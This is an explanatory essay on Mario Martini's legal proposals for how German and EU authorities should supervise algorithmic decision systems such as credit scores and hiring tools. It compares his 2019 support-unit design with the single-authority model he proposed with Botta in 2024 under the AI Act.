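# Mario Martini on who should supervise algorithms and whether Germany needs an AI agency

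## Martini's work and the German system of supervision

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law who writes about how the state should control software that makes decisions about people. Lenders use such software to score applicants, employers use it to sort job applications, and universities use it to allocate places. Martini's term "algorithm-based decision processes" covers both software that decides alone and software that only prepares a decision for a human. Since 2017 he has argued that public authorities need to check these systems because the people affected mostly cannot. This leaves open which authority should do it. When he began, Germany had no regulator for algorithms, only older regulators that each encountered them in one field of law. It now has an act on the supervision of AI, the KI-MIG, in force since 29 July 2026.

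### Career and writings

Martini came to the subject from administrative law. After a doctorate in environmental law and a professorship in Munich, he held a chair at the small German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer until June 2024. He is deputy director of the German Research Institute for Public Administration, also in Speyer. According to his publisher, Duncker & Humblot, he has led the institute's digitalisation programme since 2016. In 2018 and 2019 he sat on the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government. He now holds a chair in law and digitalisation at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. He started there in July 2024 according to the university's page *Prof. Mario Martini*, but in October 2024 according to its profile *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini*.

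Martini makes his argument about supervision in four texts. *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a Challenge for the Legal Order", Martini 2017), an article in the law journal JuristenZeitung, reported interim results of a project funded by the federal justice and consumer protection ministry. In it, Martini grouped the possible rules by when they would apply: checks before software goes into use, checks while it runs, self-regulation by industry, and liability and lawsuits afterwards. He proposed that the state inspect especially sensitive software before use, in an "Algorithmen-TÜV" named after the organisations that inspect German cars. He did not say which authority would run it.

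The book from the same project, *Blackbox Algorithmus*, came out in 2019, a year later than planned. In its 400 pages, written with the help of Michael Kolain and Jan Mysegades, Martini treats learning software as a risk technology and looks for models in the older law on managing technical risks.

Martini (2019), *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Outlines of a Control System for Algorithm-Based Decision Processes"), a report dated 1 May 2019, has a chapter on the question of authorities. Germany's consumer federation, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), commissioned it. Martini built the report on the article and the book, and he refers readers to pages 268 to 272 of *Blackbox Algorithmus* for the design of institutions, so the report also restates the book's argument on that point. The federation has an interest in stricter rules,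 and Martini recommends many, but he also wants to limit the burden on small firms and charities to what is necessary, and he rejects at least one new right for consumers.

Five years later the task was narrower, because the European Parliament had just passed the AI Act and Germany had to choose an authority to enforce it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, commissioned a legal study through its project reframe[Tech]. In that study, *Nationale KI-Aufsicht* ("National AI Supervision"), Martini and Botta (2024) compared the candidates and recommended the Federal Network Agency. Jonas Botta was Martini's colleague at the Speyer institute, and in 2022 the two had written an article on whether Germany could centralise its data protection supervision.

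### Why individuals cannot do the checking

Martini's case for public supervision starts from how little an affected person can find out. Martini argues that to judge whether a decision was lawful, someone has to know and understand the data, the steps and the weight of each criterion. Trade secrecy usually keeps the program code closed, and in learning systems the code would explain little anyway, since the system adjusts its own decision rules as it takes in data. Consent forms do not help much either. People value their privacy but click through because reading pages of terms takes more time than it seems worth. Going to court is rarely attractive for someone who has suffered a small loss, and by the time a judgment becomes final two years after the event, the software has long since changed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves a further gap. On Martini's reading,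 its special rules on automated decisions apply only where no human has a real influence on the outcome, so they do not cover a credit score that a bank clerk then takes into account. Even organised efforts struggle, as when volunteers in the OpenSCHUFA campaign donated their data to help reveal the scoring formula of a large German credit agency. Martini notes that the campaign soon reached its limits because the data were too few and too uniform.

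One response is to give individuals stronger rights, roughly as Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed. Under their proposal, people could contest a conclusion that software draws about them if nobody can verify it or if it is prone to error, and the firm would have to defend both its data and its method. Martini says this would be useful when, for example, an online platform infers from slow mouse movements that a customer is dissatisfied, but the customer is just tired or has a slow computer. Martini still rejects the right, arguing that the law gives nobody a claim to be seen by others in a particular way, that a court cannot prove a value judgement right or wrong, and that such a right would conflict with trade secrets. He considers the validity of the model's assumptions most important, and thinks a supervisory authority is best placed to test them because it has the expertise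 to look beyond the single case.

This argument is convincing for statistical validity, which no single loan applicant can test, but less so for the tired customer. An authority that examines a model as a whole may find it sound on average and never see the case of a person it assessed wrongly. But Martini keeps some tools for individuals, including labels on sensitive software, reasons for decisions, a lighter burden of proof and lawsuits by consumer associations, so supervision would not have to catch every error.

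He also conceded in 2017 that fears of abuse were so far more common than actual violations. That weakens the case for urgency, though perhaps less than it seems to, because a low count of violations does not prove much if outsiders can hardly detect them.

### The regulators he found in 2019

Martini described the supervision of sensitive software in 2019 as a patchwork. The Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) enforced competition law and could also investigate whole sectors on consumer protection grounds. The state media authorities (Landesmedienanstalten) oversaw private broadcasting and parts of the online media. The federal financial supervisor (BaFin) and the stock exchange supervisors oversaw algorithmic trading. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency worked under Germany's equal treatment act, and the data protection authorities worked under the GDPR.

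Finance was well ahead of the other fields. Firms that traded by algorithm had to label their orders, keep records and answer supervisors' questions, and high-frequency trading in principle required a permit. The rules even covered software that only decides that a human should handle an order further, within limits. The GDPR's special rules miss such half-automated cases. Martini thought BaFin possibly had the broadest experience of these authorities in checking algorithmic processes, but its mandate in this area was to protect the trading systems and did not include privacy.

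Suppose a credit score puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage. A data protection authority can examine how the firm handled personal data, but Martini says it lacks expertise in equality law. The Anti-Discrimination Agency has that expertise but lacks deep knowledge of data protection. If the firm dominates its market, the Cartel Office may also investigate. It considered data protection law in its competition case against Meta, and Martini and Botta report that the EU Court of Justice approved this approach in principle. Three authorities could therefore investigate the same score, each with only part of the necessary expertise.

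In 2019, Martini proposed leaving the decisions with these specialist regulators and giving them a federal support unit with technical staff. His 2019 list does not include the Federal Network Agency, the regulator of energy, telecommunications, post and rail networks that he and Botta recommended in 2024.

### The Länder and the eighteen data protection authorities

A good part of the patchwork comes from the German constitution, the Basic Law. Germany is a federation of 16 states, the Länder, which by default carry out federal statutes and directly applicable EU law as well as their own statutes. The federation has only a few authorities for such work. In fields where it may legislate, including economic law, it can set up a new federal authority or give the task to an existing one. An ordinary statute can therefore move supervision of private companies to the federal level.

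Each level of government in Germany supervises its own public bodies, and Martini and Botta count this among the core elements of statehood. A federal regulator could therefore take over checks on a Land authority's use of facial recognition only after a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the federation and the Länder.

Product safety is an example of how the default works in practice. State inspection of factories dates from a Prussian law of 1853, and the trade inspectorates of the Länder still do most of the checking of technical equipment and consumer goods. Some products, such as medical devices, cars and aircraft, have a federal authority. Up to 80 offices across the country apply product safety law, and Martini and Botta describe the resulting enforcement as uneven, especially where no federal body has taken charge.

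Data protection follows the same pattern with fewer offices. The Federal Data Protection Commissioner (BfDI) supervises only federal bodies and telecommunications firms. The Länder supervise almost everything else. Each has one authority for its own public bodies and the private firms established there, except Bavaria, which has a separate authority for each sector. Including the federal commissioner, there are 18 authorities. Two competing lenders with the same scoring software therefore answer to different authorities if one is in Frankfurt, in Hesse, and the other is in Hamburg.

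EU law guarantees the complete independence of all 18 data protection authorities, so no ministry may instruct or supervise them. They coordinate through a joint conference, but its resolutions are not binding. A federal bill of February 2024 was meant to establish the conference formally, also without binding powers. Martini and Botta remark that many people regard the enforcement of the GDPR by 18 authorities as a warning, since having more authorities makes it more likely that the same rule will be interpreted differently. The risk is plausible, but they give no example here of two authorities reaching opposite results.

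### What the AI Act asks of each member state

The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, applies to nearly all sectors of the economy and follows the approach of product safety law. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already needed a safety assessment under EU law; others are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes that the Act lists in an annex. EU bodies coordinate supervision, but the member states carry out most of it. Martini and Botta divide the national authorities' work into three tasks.

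The first concerns checks before a system reaches the market. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment, which tests, among other things, whether they have managed the risks, documented the technology and written proper instructions. For stand-alone systems, the provider normally carries out this assessment itself. An outside body is involved chiefly for biometric systems, such as those that identify people or read their emotions. Each member state needs a notifying authority to designate and monitor these bodies. The Act therefore does not include the general state inspection before use that Martini had floated in 2017.

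Market surveillance, the largest task, begins once a system is on sale or in use. Providers must report serious incidents and malfunctions to the market surveillance authority. The authority can demand data for an investigation, order corrections, have a system withdrawn or recalled, and impose penalties. It is also the contact point for the public and for authorities elsewhere. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control and the courts, the Act assigns this role mainly to the data protection authorities, so a country that picks a different regulator must still involve them.

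National authorities must also support innovation. They have to set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new systems under supervision, sometimes in real conditions, and they are supposed to help small and medium-sized firms comply. An agency that only enforces rules would be unfamiliar with this work.

A member state may give all of this to one authority or divide it among several. Each authority must act independently, a requirement that Martini and Botta interpret strictly. It also needs enough money and equipment, and staff who understand AI, data, fundamental rights and safety risks. The same authority may have to examine both health apps and hiring algorithms.

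In 2019 Martini started from the rights that software can harm and looked for regulators who knew the law protecting those rights. The AI Act instead treats AI primarily as a product, and in Germany the trade inspectorates of the Länder, which were not on his 2019 list, check products by default. Martini and Botta advise against using the inspectorates because their enforcement is uneven, and because they answer to ministries and so lack the independence that the two authors believe the Act requires.

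## One central authority or several specialist regulators

The simplest remedy for the patchwork would be to have one federal authority supervise all sensitive software. In 2019 Martini conceded that this had some appeal, mainly because a central office could quickly build up technical expertise in one place. People who can test learning software are scarce. Daniel Krupka, managing director of the German Informatics Society, complained in DMEXCO's *AI*, a news article from a digital trade fair, that too few people had the necessary knowledge. If the Cartel Office, the financial supervisor and 18 data protection authorities all look for such people, some will probably find none.

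A single authority would also interpret each rule consistently, so a firm that operates across Germany would get one answer about its software. Martini and Botta add that lawsuits against the authority would go to the same courts, so judges would gain experience too. People who complain would have one contact, so a rejected loan applicant, for example, would not have to work out whether the problem falls under data protection, equal treatment or competition law.

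Regulators can make good use of scarce technicians by employing them together. Uniform interpretation and a single point of contact are harder to achieve because they also require one authority to make the decisions. Martini's 2019 proposal would pool the technicians but leave decisions with the existing authorities.

### Proposals for an agency, 2016 to 2018

The Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, or SVRV, which advises the federal justice and consumer protection ministry, called for a "digital agency" in its December 2016 report *Verbraucherrecht 2.0*. It argued that the state needed expertise to regulate and monitor software, and that Germany had no centre for such expertise. It cited as models the Netherlands, which had merged three authorities into one with more than 500 staff, and Britain, which had a joint competition and consumer authority with 700. It also cited the United States,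 where the Federal Trade Commission had a research office that supplied technical expertise on subjects such as data security and algorithmic transparency.

The council wanted the German agency to run its own investigations, pay for outside research, develop codes of conduct with firms and consumers, and propose legislation. But it wanted the Cartel Office to take on this work, along with consumer protection and breaches of the equal treatment act. The council thought a separate authority might be easier to push through, since all ministries would have to give up powers equally, but could prove dysfunctional without links to competition, consumer and anti-discrimination law. Martini raises much the same objection to a new authority, among others.

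Two years later, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Erich Schweighofer and Christoph Sorge, wrote a study for the council. According to DMEXCO, they wanted a legal duty to test decision software, once there were rules for proper tests. They also suggested a digital agency to build up the state's expertise, advise firms and officials, and inform the public. Martini cites the study as proposing an "agency for ADM systems" (algorithmic decision-making systems) or a project-based alternative. He also cites both German proposals as similar to his own support unit, so they were closer to his position than the word "agency" suggests.

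Martini refers to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) for a body at EU level, though the article mainly disputes that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. There is a reasonable case for European supervision, since firms sell the same software in many countries. Martini warned that strict national rules would drive digital firms to more lenient member states, but he used this to argue for European rules and left supervision to national authorities.

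### Martini's objections to a single authority

Martini wrote in 2019 that a separate authority was neither a sensible goal nor a realistic one. He gave three reasons.

Algorithms cut across fields of law, as with the credit score that three authorities could investigate. A central authority would need expertise in each field and would have to take tasks away from the regulators that already have it. Martini cites the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which recommended sector-by-sector regulation in the United States for similar reasons. But this shows only that supervision needs lawyers from several fields, and they could all work for the same authority. Martini and Botta later suggested something like this for the AI Act. Their central authority would have departments for different subjects and could borrow staff from bodies such as the Anti-Discrimination Agency, at least in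 the early years.

Of the objections to a central authority, Martini gave most weight to the federal system. The Länder carry out most federal law, and they also have their own statutes, such as their data protection acts, which the federation has no power to enforce. The present constitution therefore rules out a federal authority that supervises every algorithm in Germany. However, Martini acknowledged in a footnote that the federation could use its power over economic law to make the BfDI responsible for the data protection supervision of all private bodies. The objection therefore does not rule out a federal authority that supervises only private firms.

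Martini's remaining objection comes from EU law. The GDPR obliges member states to maintain independent data protection authorities and give them adequate resources, and a German statute cannot override this. Germany could set up an algorithm authority beside them, but two authorities would then examine the same credit score, and people would no longer have a single point of contact. Martini concluded that supervision would have to stay with the specialist regulators for the foreseeable future.

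### The support unit

The specialist regulators would still be short of technicians, and the support unit, a federal service authority, was meant to provide them. Martini modelled it partly on the PTB, the national metrology institute, which is a scientific authority under the economics ministry. His other model was the BSI, the federal office for information security, which sets security standards for federal bodies and issues certificates. He hoped the unit could become as important for algorithm-based decision processes as the BSI had become for IT security.

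If a data protection authority suspected that a credit score put one group at a disadvantage, it could ask the unit for help. A team of specialists would test the software and report which factors drive the result. The authority would then decide whether the lender had broken the law and what it must change. If the Anti-Discrimination Agency were looking into the same score, it could use the same findings. Between cases, the unit would develop test methods, help turn legal requirements into technical standards and train audit teams. It would work for both federal and Länder authorities. Firms with especially sensitive software might have to give the unit permanent technical access.

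The legal basis is Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, which lets the federation create new authorities in fields where it may legislate. Martini noted that Germany could do this immediately, without any change to the GDPR.

The regulators would still make the decisions because they have the legal powers and know their field of law. Martini does not put it this way, but the arrangement also avoids his own objections, because a unit that only investigates would take no tasks away from the Länder or the data protection authorities.

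The unit would not make enforcement uniform, however, because eighteen data protection authorities could read the same test report and still disagree about what the GDPR requires. Martini also made the division of labour less clear by suggesting that the state might give the unit some market and product surveillance tools. If these included the power to order corrections, the unit would itself be a regulator, and he did not explain what would happen if it disagreed with the others.

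### The Data Ethics Commission

The Data Ethics Commission made a similar proposal in October 2019, five months after Martini's report. It wanted a nationwide "competence centre for algorithmic systems" to support the specialist regulators with technical and regulatory expertise, according to a summary by the consumer federation vzbv (2020). Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* lists the centre alongside better-equipped authorities and an EU regulation on algorithmic systems. Martini and Botta also credit the Commission with the idea of a network of supervisors for critical algorithmic systems and the advice to build on existing authorities.

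The Commission wrote the report collectively, and the text does not show which passages reflect Martini's views. Because he was a member, the report is not independent backing for his proposed support unit. It had little immediate effect on this point, and a year later vzbv (2020) could see no government plans to set up the centre.

### Why the 2024 study favours one authority

Under the AI Act, Germany now had to name authorities for market surveillance, work that up to 80 offices already did for other products. Martini and Botta recommend giving as much of the new supervision as possible to one federal authority. They expect it to interpret the Act uniformly, and they borrow the principle of "one product, one authority" from product safety law. They also recommend that it designate the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments, so that it could use the same expertise for both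 tasks.

Martini and Botta have little evidence that enforcement by many offices works badly. For their claim that enforcement is uneven, they cite a 2009 article by Thomas Klindt on market surveillance in general. Klindt's title calls for a central office of the Länder, which would not be a federal authority. The claim is plausible, since 80 offices with no common superior are unlikely to handle every case alike, but Martini and Botta do not show how often the offices handle cases differently or how much harm this does.

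The EU's AI Act creates a European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states help coordinate how national authorities apply the Act. Each state is supposed to present a single position there, but EU law does not prescribe who represents it. Martini and Botta would send the authority with the main responsibility for enforcement, because it could draw on its own cases. A representative of dozens of authorities would first have to find out what they all thought.

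Martini and Botta propose that this authority work in a network that could include the BfDI, the financial supervisor BaFin, the PTB and the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The network could grow out of a group of six federal authorities that began to cooperate more formally in early 2024, with working groups and annual meetings of their heads.

In the 2019 design, a central support unit helped specialist regulators make decisions. The 2024 network reverses these roles, with specialists sharing their knowledge with a central authority that makes the decisions.

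### How far the constitution allows it

For private firms, an ordinary federal statute is enough. Martini and Botta base this on the federation's powers over civil and economic law, which include consumer protection. The federation may use its power over economic law only where a national rule is necessary, for example to preserve the country's legal or economic unity, and they consider this condition met. Article 87(3) permits a federal authority but no regional branches with their own territory, so the authority would have to cover the whole country itself.

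Public bodies also have duties under the AI Act, even when they only use a system that someone else built. The federation cannot take over their supervision by statute. A treaty with the Länder could create a joint supervisor, but the constitution forbids a third level of government between the federation and the Länder, and every official act must be clearly attributable to one or the other. If a joint body only coordinates the existing authorities, Martini and Botta expect it to become too slow for such a fast-changing technology. If it makes decisions that bind outsiders, it oversteps a constitutional limit. They find no existing model for such a body. The closest examples, the joint bodies of the state media authorities and the joint gambling authority, involve only the Länder.

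The alternative is a constitutional amendment. Martini and Botta suggest adding an Article 91f to the part of the Basic Law on joint tasks and administrative cooperation. It would permit the joint administration that is otherwise forbidden, but it would need two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Without a treaty or an amendment, the Länder would have to supervise the AI systems of their own ministries and of local authorities. Martini and Botta suggest giving this task to the Länder data protection commissioners, who already do similar work.

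### Whether Martini changed his position

Martini and Botta do not compare their recommendation with the one from 2019, so any explanation of the change is an interpretation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Both times, Martini advised against founding a new authority, and both designs leave the data protection authorities their work under the GDPR. The AI Act also created a task that no German authority had yet, so a federal regulator could assume it without taking much work from other authorities.

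But the new task does not fully explain the change. In 2019 Martini also asked for new duties, including risk management and statistically valid models, and he still wanted the specialist regulators to enforce the law. This was probably because he proposed that the EU write both duties into the GDPR, which would have made the data protection authorities responsible for them. The EU instead passed a separate act based on product safety law and let each member state choose a single authority to enforce it. This difference probably accounts for most of the change.

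The federal system explains less of it, because Article 87(3) of the constitution already allowed a federal authority for private firms in 2019. Martini mentioned this option in his footnote on data protection and relied on the same article for the support unit.

The two positions also differ on expertise. In 2019, Martini saw the variety of legal fields as a reason against a single authority. The AI Act covers just as many fields, yet Martini and Botta now argue that authorities should share their specialist knowledge through close exchange and leave enforcement in one place. They may be right, but if so, such exchange could probably have helped a central authority in 2019 too.

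### One hiring tool, two users

Software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system under the AI Act. Suppose a firm in Frankfurt and a ministry of the Land of Hesse both use the same product, sold by a private company. The table compares the main supervisors of each use, assuming no new treaty or constitutional amendment. It leaves out the Anti-Discrimination Agency, which could investigate unequal treatment under either design.

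| User | 2019 design | 2024 design |
|---|---|---|
| Firm in Frankfurt | Hessian data protection commissioner, with technical help from the support unit | Federal Network Agency for the AI Act; Hessian commissioner for data protection |
| Hessian ministry | Hessian data protection commissioner, with technical help from the support unit | A Land authority for the AI Act, possibly the Hessian commissioner; Hessian commissioner for data protection |

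The 2019 design is simpler within Hesse, where one commissioner supervises both the firm and the ministry and can rely on one test report. Under the 2024 design, the firm answers to two authorities, including the federal regulator. The ministry, which the federal regulator cannot supervise, may answer to only one. The principle of one system and one authority could therefore hold for the ministry but not for the firm.

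If the software unfairly marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, the Federal Network Agency could order the company that sells it to correct the fault. This would also benefit the ministry, which uses the same product. But the Hessian commissioner would still judge how the ministry uses the tool and might find the correction insufficient.

The 2024 design leads to more consistent decisions once a second firm, in Hamburg, buys the software. Under the 2019 design, Hamburg's commissioner could read the same test report as Hesse's and reach a different conclusion. The two commissioners could still disagree about data protection under the 2024 design, but the Federal Network Agency would decide for both firms whether the tool complies with the AI Act.

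## Inspection powers, audits and private inspectors

An authority can only judge software if it can find out what the software does. Martini wants to give supervisors broad powers to inspect and test it, and to require firms to cooperate. Because the state has few people who can do this work, he also considers how much of it private auditors could do.

### What a supervisor should be able to examine

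Because the source code of learning software explains little, Martini wants authorities to see the learning mechanisms, the underlying data and the results as well. Data protection authorities can already demand information and access to personal data under the GDPR, and the Cartel Office and the financial supervisors have investigative powers in their own fields.

A system's results often give the first sign of a problem. Martini proposes "control algorithms", programs that search a system's decisions for anomalies, especially discrimination. They use much the same statistical methods as the system under review to work out which factors carry the most weight and whether the system decides as its operator claims. An authority can use them even if it cannot see the code. One of Martini's examples is software that rates employees and learns to associate long working hours with outstanding performance.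 It puts women at a disadvantage, even without data on sex, because they work part-time far more often. A control algorithm could detect the lower ratings, but only if the authority knows which employees are women. Discrimination by ethnic origin is harder to detect because many firms do not record ethnic origin.

Martini also wants operators to provide a technical interface through which the authority can test the live system at any time. Learning software changes in use, so a copy handed over last year may no longer match the version that makes the decisions. For especially sensitive fields, he can imagine automated real-time monitoring, which the United States introduced for its capital markets in November 2018.

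Under Martini's proposal, operators whose software barely affects anyone's fundamental rights might not need the interface. An operator could also move into a lower risk class by anonymising data or training on synthetic data, if the authority confirmed the change. Firms that deliberately rated their own risk too low would face penalties.

To protect trade secrets, Martini relies on closed proceedings, in which an authority or court examines confidential material without showing it to the other side. This is a reasonable compromise, but a rejected loan applicant who sues, for example, may have to accept findings about the software that she cannot check herself.

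### Testing a credit score

Martini considers state supervision particularly important for credit scoring. In his 2017 article, he gives the example of someone in Neukölln, a poorer part of Berlin, who has to expect worse terms than an equally solvent person in well-off Charlottenburg. If the authority received a complaint about such a score, it could use Martini's tools as follows (the figures are invented).

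The authority first runs a control algorithm over past decisions. Among borrowers who repaid in full, the score had put 30% of those from Neukölln in the most expensive band, but only 15% of those from Charlottenburg. This difference is suspicious but proves little, because the borrowers from Neukölln may have had lower incomes or more debt.

It then uses the interface to submit pairs of fictitious applicants who differ only in their address. If the applicant from Neukölln keeps getting the lower score, the address affects the score. If both get the same score, the cause must be something else, perhaps another item of data that is more common in one district.

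If the address does matter, the authority looks at the training data and the model. Martini wants the law to require a statistically valid link between the data that go into a score and the outcome it predicts. The credit agency would have to show that an address helps predict default even when income and payment history are known. The address might still be ruled out, because Martini would also exclude criteria that are relevant but legally impermissible. These could include an address that effectively stands in for ethnic origin.

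Borrowers could also use the test results in court. Under Martini's proposal, they would only have to present facts that make the use of an impermissible criterion more likely than not. The credit agency would then have to rebut the claim, for example with logs of what its software did. Martini favours compulsory logs for software that can cause lasting damage, although he concedes that they can be extremely expensive for networked or learning systems. For less sensitive uses, he would let operators decide how much to record, but they would lose in court if they could not prove that the system had worked lawfully.

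The volunteers in the OpenSCHUFA campaign could not run such tests because they had only the records that people donated. To isolate the effect of an address, they would have needed records from many people who were alike in almost everything else. An authority with access to the live system can enter fictitious people who differ only in their address.

### Why consumer groups would get no direct access

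Martini sees some appeal in opening the interface to consumer associations and arbitration bodies too, since they protect the people affected. He decides against it mainly because thorough tests can expose a firm's most valuable trade secrets, which he considers a disproportionate interference with its property and its freedom to do business. Tests can also make a system slower or less stable. A single result may show a real fault or only an apparent one, and in 2019 there were no common legal or technical standards for telling them apart.

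Only the argument about trade secrets clearly distinguishes consumer groups from authorities. An official test can also slow a system down or raise a false alarm, and Martini's suggestion of limiting the number of tests would work for both. The concern about secrets is serious, because a firm has more reason to trust officials bound by confidentiality than an association that may soon sue it.

As a substitute, authorised associations would get an enforceable right to make the authority carry out a test. Martini compares this to a German criminal procedure that lets a victim ask a court to make prosecutors bring charges. The association would have to present evidence that the software may be breaking the law, and prove that without the test it could not properly use its own rights, such as the right to sue on behalf of consumers.

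This would prevent an authority from ignoring a well-founded complaint. The first condition is difficult to meet, however, since Martini himself says that outsiders can hardly substantiate a suspicion about a score. If the threshold were high, associations would need the results of a test before they could obtain one. A campaign like OpenSCHUFA would be more useful under a low threshold, because data too limited to prove discrimination may still justify a closer look.

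### The check before use

The "Algorithmen-TÜV" of 2017 would have examined software before anyone used it. For conventional programs, inspectors would check the code and whether the software used its data correctly. For learning software, they would also check whether the training followed set standards. Martini hoped that regulating the training material would shape the patterns a system later looks for, and he compared this to bringing up a child.

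He wanted the check to be mandatory in principle for software that public authorities use. Private operators would need it only in especially sensitive fields or where there was a threat of serious harm. The article gives no separate reason for the difference, but it is probably that fundamental rights in the constitution bind the state directly and, as Martini notes in 2019, bind private firms only indirectly.

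By 2019 he had become more cautious and wrote that an approval procedure usually goes too far because it burdens firms and can hold back economic growth. He still considered it appropriate for software that public authorities use to allocate university places, welfare benefits or subsidies. He also mentioned care robots, which can injure people, and systems that could seriously affect elections or public debate. In Martini's view, Germany could not have introduced a general check for private firms by itself, because the GDPR leaves no room for a national approval requirement for data processing as such. Germany could require approval for other reasons, such as protecting health.

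Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, also rejected general advance approval of algorithms, which consumer advocates, politicians and industry representatives had urged. In *Does BaFin have a general approval process for algorithms?*, BaFin (2020) argued that an algorithm that suits one purpose can produce useless results for another, and that the results also depend on the data. BaFin therefore supervises the whole decision process, from the data to the result, and concentrates on the greatest risks. It considered a large-scale review unfeasible and, for most algorithms in finance, hardly worthwhile. It also argued that approval could slow innovation and hold software to stricter standards than people who do comparable work.

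Martini could accept most of this, since he also thinks that approval should be the exception. BaFin's point about context supports his view that supervisors must look at data and results as well as code. He concedes that software is often more consistent than human judgement, but he would probably object to the comparison with people, because outsiders can hardly trace how a learning system reaches its results and the system may change while it is in use.

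BaFin also noted that it had no legal basis for general approval, but that is no argument against creating one. The law already requires BaFin to approve some models, including those that banks and insurers use to calculate how much capital they need. Even then, BaFin judges only whether a model suits its purpose. Approval is therefore possible where the law defines the task and sets minimum requirements. BaFin justifies these exceptions by the risk to the firms and financial stability, whereas Martini would base his exceptions on the harm to the people affected.

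In *Staatliche oder private Algorithmenregulierung?* ("State or Private Regulation of Algorithms?"), the legal scholar Spiecker gen. Döhmann contrasts two legal traditions that differ on how much a legislature must know about a danger before it acts. Police law requires enough experience to estimate how likely harm is. In technology and environmental law, the precautionary principle allows the state to act while the consequences are still uncertain, and even to ban a technique. She thinks this principle suits AI especially well because AI's effects are hard to predict. On this view, a legislature has broad freedom to require checks before use, although she adds that the law hardly ever obliges it to regulate.

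Martini also compares algorithms with risky technologies such as genetic engineering, but he is more reluctant than Spiecker gen. Döhmann to act on uncertainty alone. In 2017 he warned legislators against letting fear guide them, and he wanted the burden on firms to depend on their size and capacity. The two positions are compatible, since Spiecker gen. Döhmann describes what the state may do, while Martini is concerned with what would be wise.

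### Audits over the whole life cycle

Martini already recognised a weakness of checks before use in 2017, when he compared complex software to a chameleon because updates and learning keep changing it. A certificate describes the version that the inspectors saw. If a credit agency retrains its model every month, a certificate from January is weak evidence of how the model calculates scores in December.

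In 2019 he therefore preferred audits repeated throughout a system's life. The state would define quality requirements for algorithms, training and data, and private bodies would check whether firms met them. He mentioned the organic food label as a working example of private inspection under public rules. His model for continuous audits was the EU's eco-audit regulation, under which organisations voluntarily review their environmental performance, publish a statement and have an accredited private verifier check it at regular intervals.

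A firm that expects to fail a voluntary audit will probably not take part. Martini partly addressed this problem by suggesting that the legislature could make certification or an external audit compulsory for the most sensitive software. However, he thought that only the EU could introduce incentives for audits of data processing, because the GDPR already regulates certification in this field.

Auditors also have a reason not to be too strict, because the firm they audit usually chooses and pays them. The authority could reduce this risk by using the interface to repeat some of the auditor's tests. Audits would then save the authority work without replacing its own inspections.

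### Two kinds of private inspector

Private bodies could also work for the authority itself. German law offers two main ways to arrange this, which differ in who makes the decision.

An administrative helper assists an authority and follows its instructions, while the authority keeps the power to decide. Martini's two examples are DEGES, a company that helps plan and build federal trunk roads, and IQWiG, a medical evidence institute that reviews research and assesses the costs and benefits of drugs. IQWiG's analyses help officials prepare decisions, but the institute has no official powers of its own.

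Martini suggests that the state could found a company modelled on IQWiG to test software and prepare supervisory measures. Such a company might recruit specialists more easily than a public authority could. But he says it would need much stronger legal safeguards than IQWiG, because its inspectors would enter firms' systems and see their trade secrets, whereas IQWiG mostly evaluates published studies. The company also could not take final decisions.

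An entrusted private body exercises official powers in its own name and counts as an authority in its dealings with the public. TÜV organisations do this when they inspect cars, and notaries do it when they handle the transfer of land. A statute must authorise this, and Martini says it must also protect the trade secrets of the firms under inspection.

Martini called the "Algorithmen-TÜV" of 2017 a state procedure, so despite its name it was not necessarily a job for private inspectors. In 2019 he considered both forms legally possible but recommended them only for limited areas, such as particular certification or audit tasks. This seems sensible, because an inspector looking for unfair credit scores would have nothing comparable to the fairly settled list of defects that car inspectors use, and would have to make more of the legal judgement.

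### A code with a duty to explain

Martini has little confidence in purely voluntary codes of conduct. He wrote in 2017 that firms often use them as a fig leaf, citing the European Commission's efforts to get Facebook to deal with defamatory and racist posts through self-regulation. In 2019 he added that many codes are vague, carry no sanctions and largely repeat existing law. He also doubted that codes change programmers' decisions, citing research by Andrew McNamara and colleagues.

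Spiecker gen. Döhmann's account of market failure helps explain why. She notes that the people who profit from AI typically don't bear its burdens, and that outsiders know little about how it decides. She uses this to justify regulation in general, but it also suggests that a firm has little reason to correct a bias that mainly harms other people and that nobody else can see.

Martini's alternative is an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex". A government commission would write recommendations for the use of sensitive software. Its members would come from consumer groups, civil society, software firms, public administration and research. Providers would not have to follow the recommendations, but each year they would have to publish a statement on whether they did. They would have to name any recommendation they departed from and give their reasons. An authority could fine them for a false statement.

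This "comply or explain" rule comes from German company law, where listed companies must make a similar statement about the Corporate Governance Code. A credit agency, for example, could refuse to follow a recommendation against using addresses, but it would have to say so publicly. If it claimed to follow the recommendation and an inspection showed otherwise, it would face a fine. The Codex therefore depends on inspection powers, because without them nobody could easily prove a statement false.

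Martini also expects firms to comply because they fear for their reputation with consumers. This is less convincing, because he argues elsewhere that people click through consent forms without reading them, and they are unlikely to read annual statements about algorithms either. Journalists, competitors and consumer associations might read them, but their scrutiny would probably put more pressure on well-known brands than on firms that sell scoring software to banks.

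Germany could not introduce the Codex on its own either. The GDPR sets out which forms of self-regulation member states may use for data processing, and Martini found no "comply or explain" rule among them.

### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act relies more on firms than Martini's "Algorithmen-TÜV" would have. Martini and Botta explain that when providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment, they work mainly from their own technical documentation.

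Outside assessment is the exception, even for biometric systems. In the version of the Act that Martini and Botta describe, providers of these systems must have them assessed externally only while there are no harmonised technical standards or common specifications. Once those exist, these providers too can assess their own systems.

The market surveillance authority can demand data for an investigation, which is part of what Martini wanted in 2019. The interface he proposed would also have let the authority test a system at any time, without waiting for an incident or a complaint.

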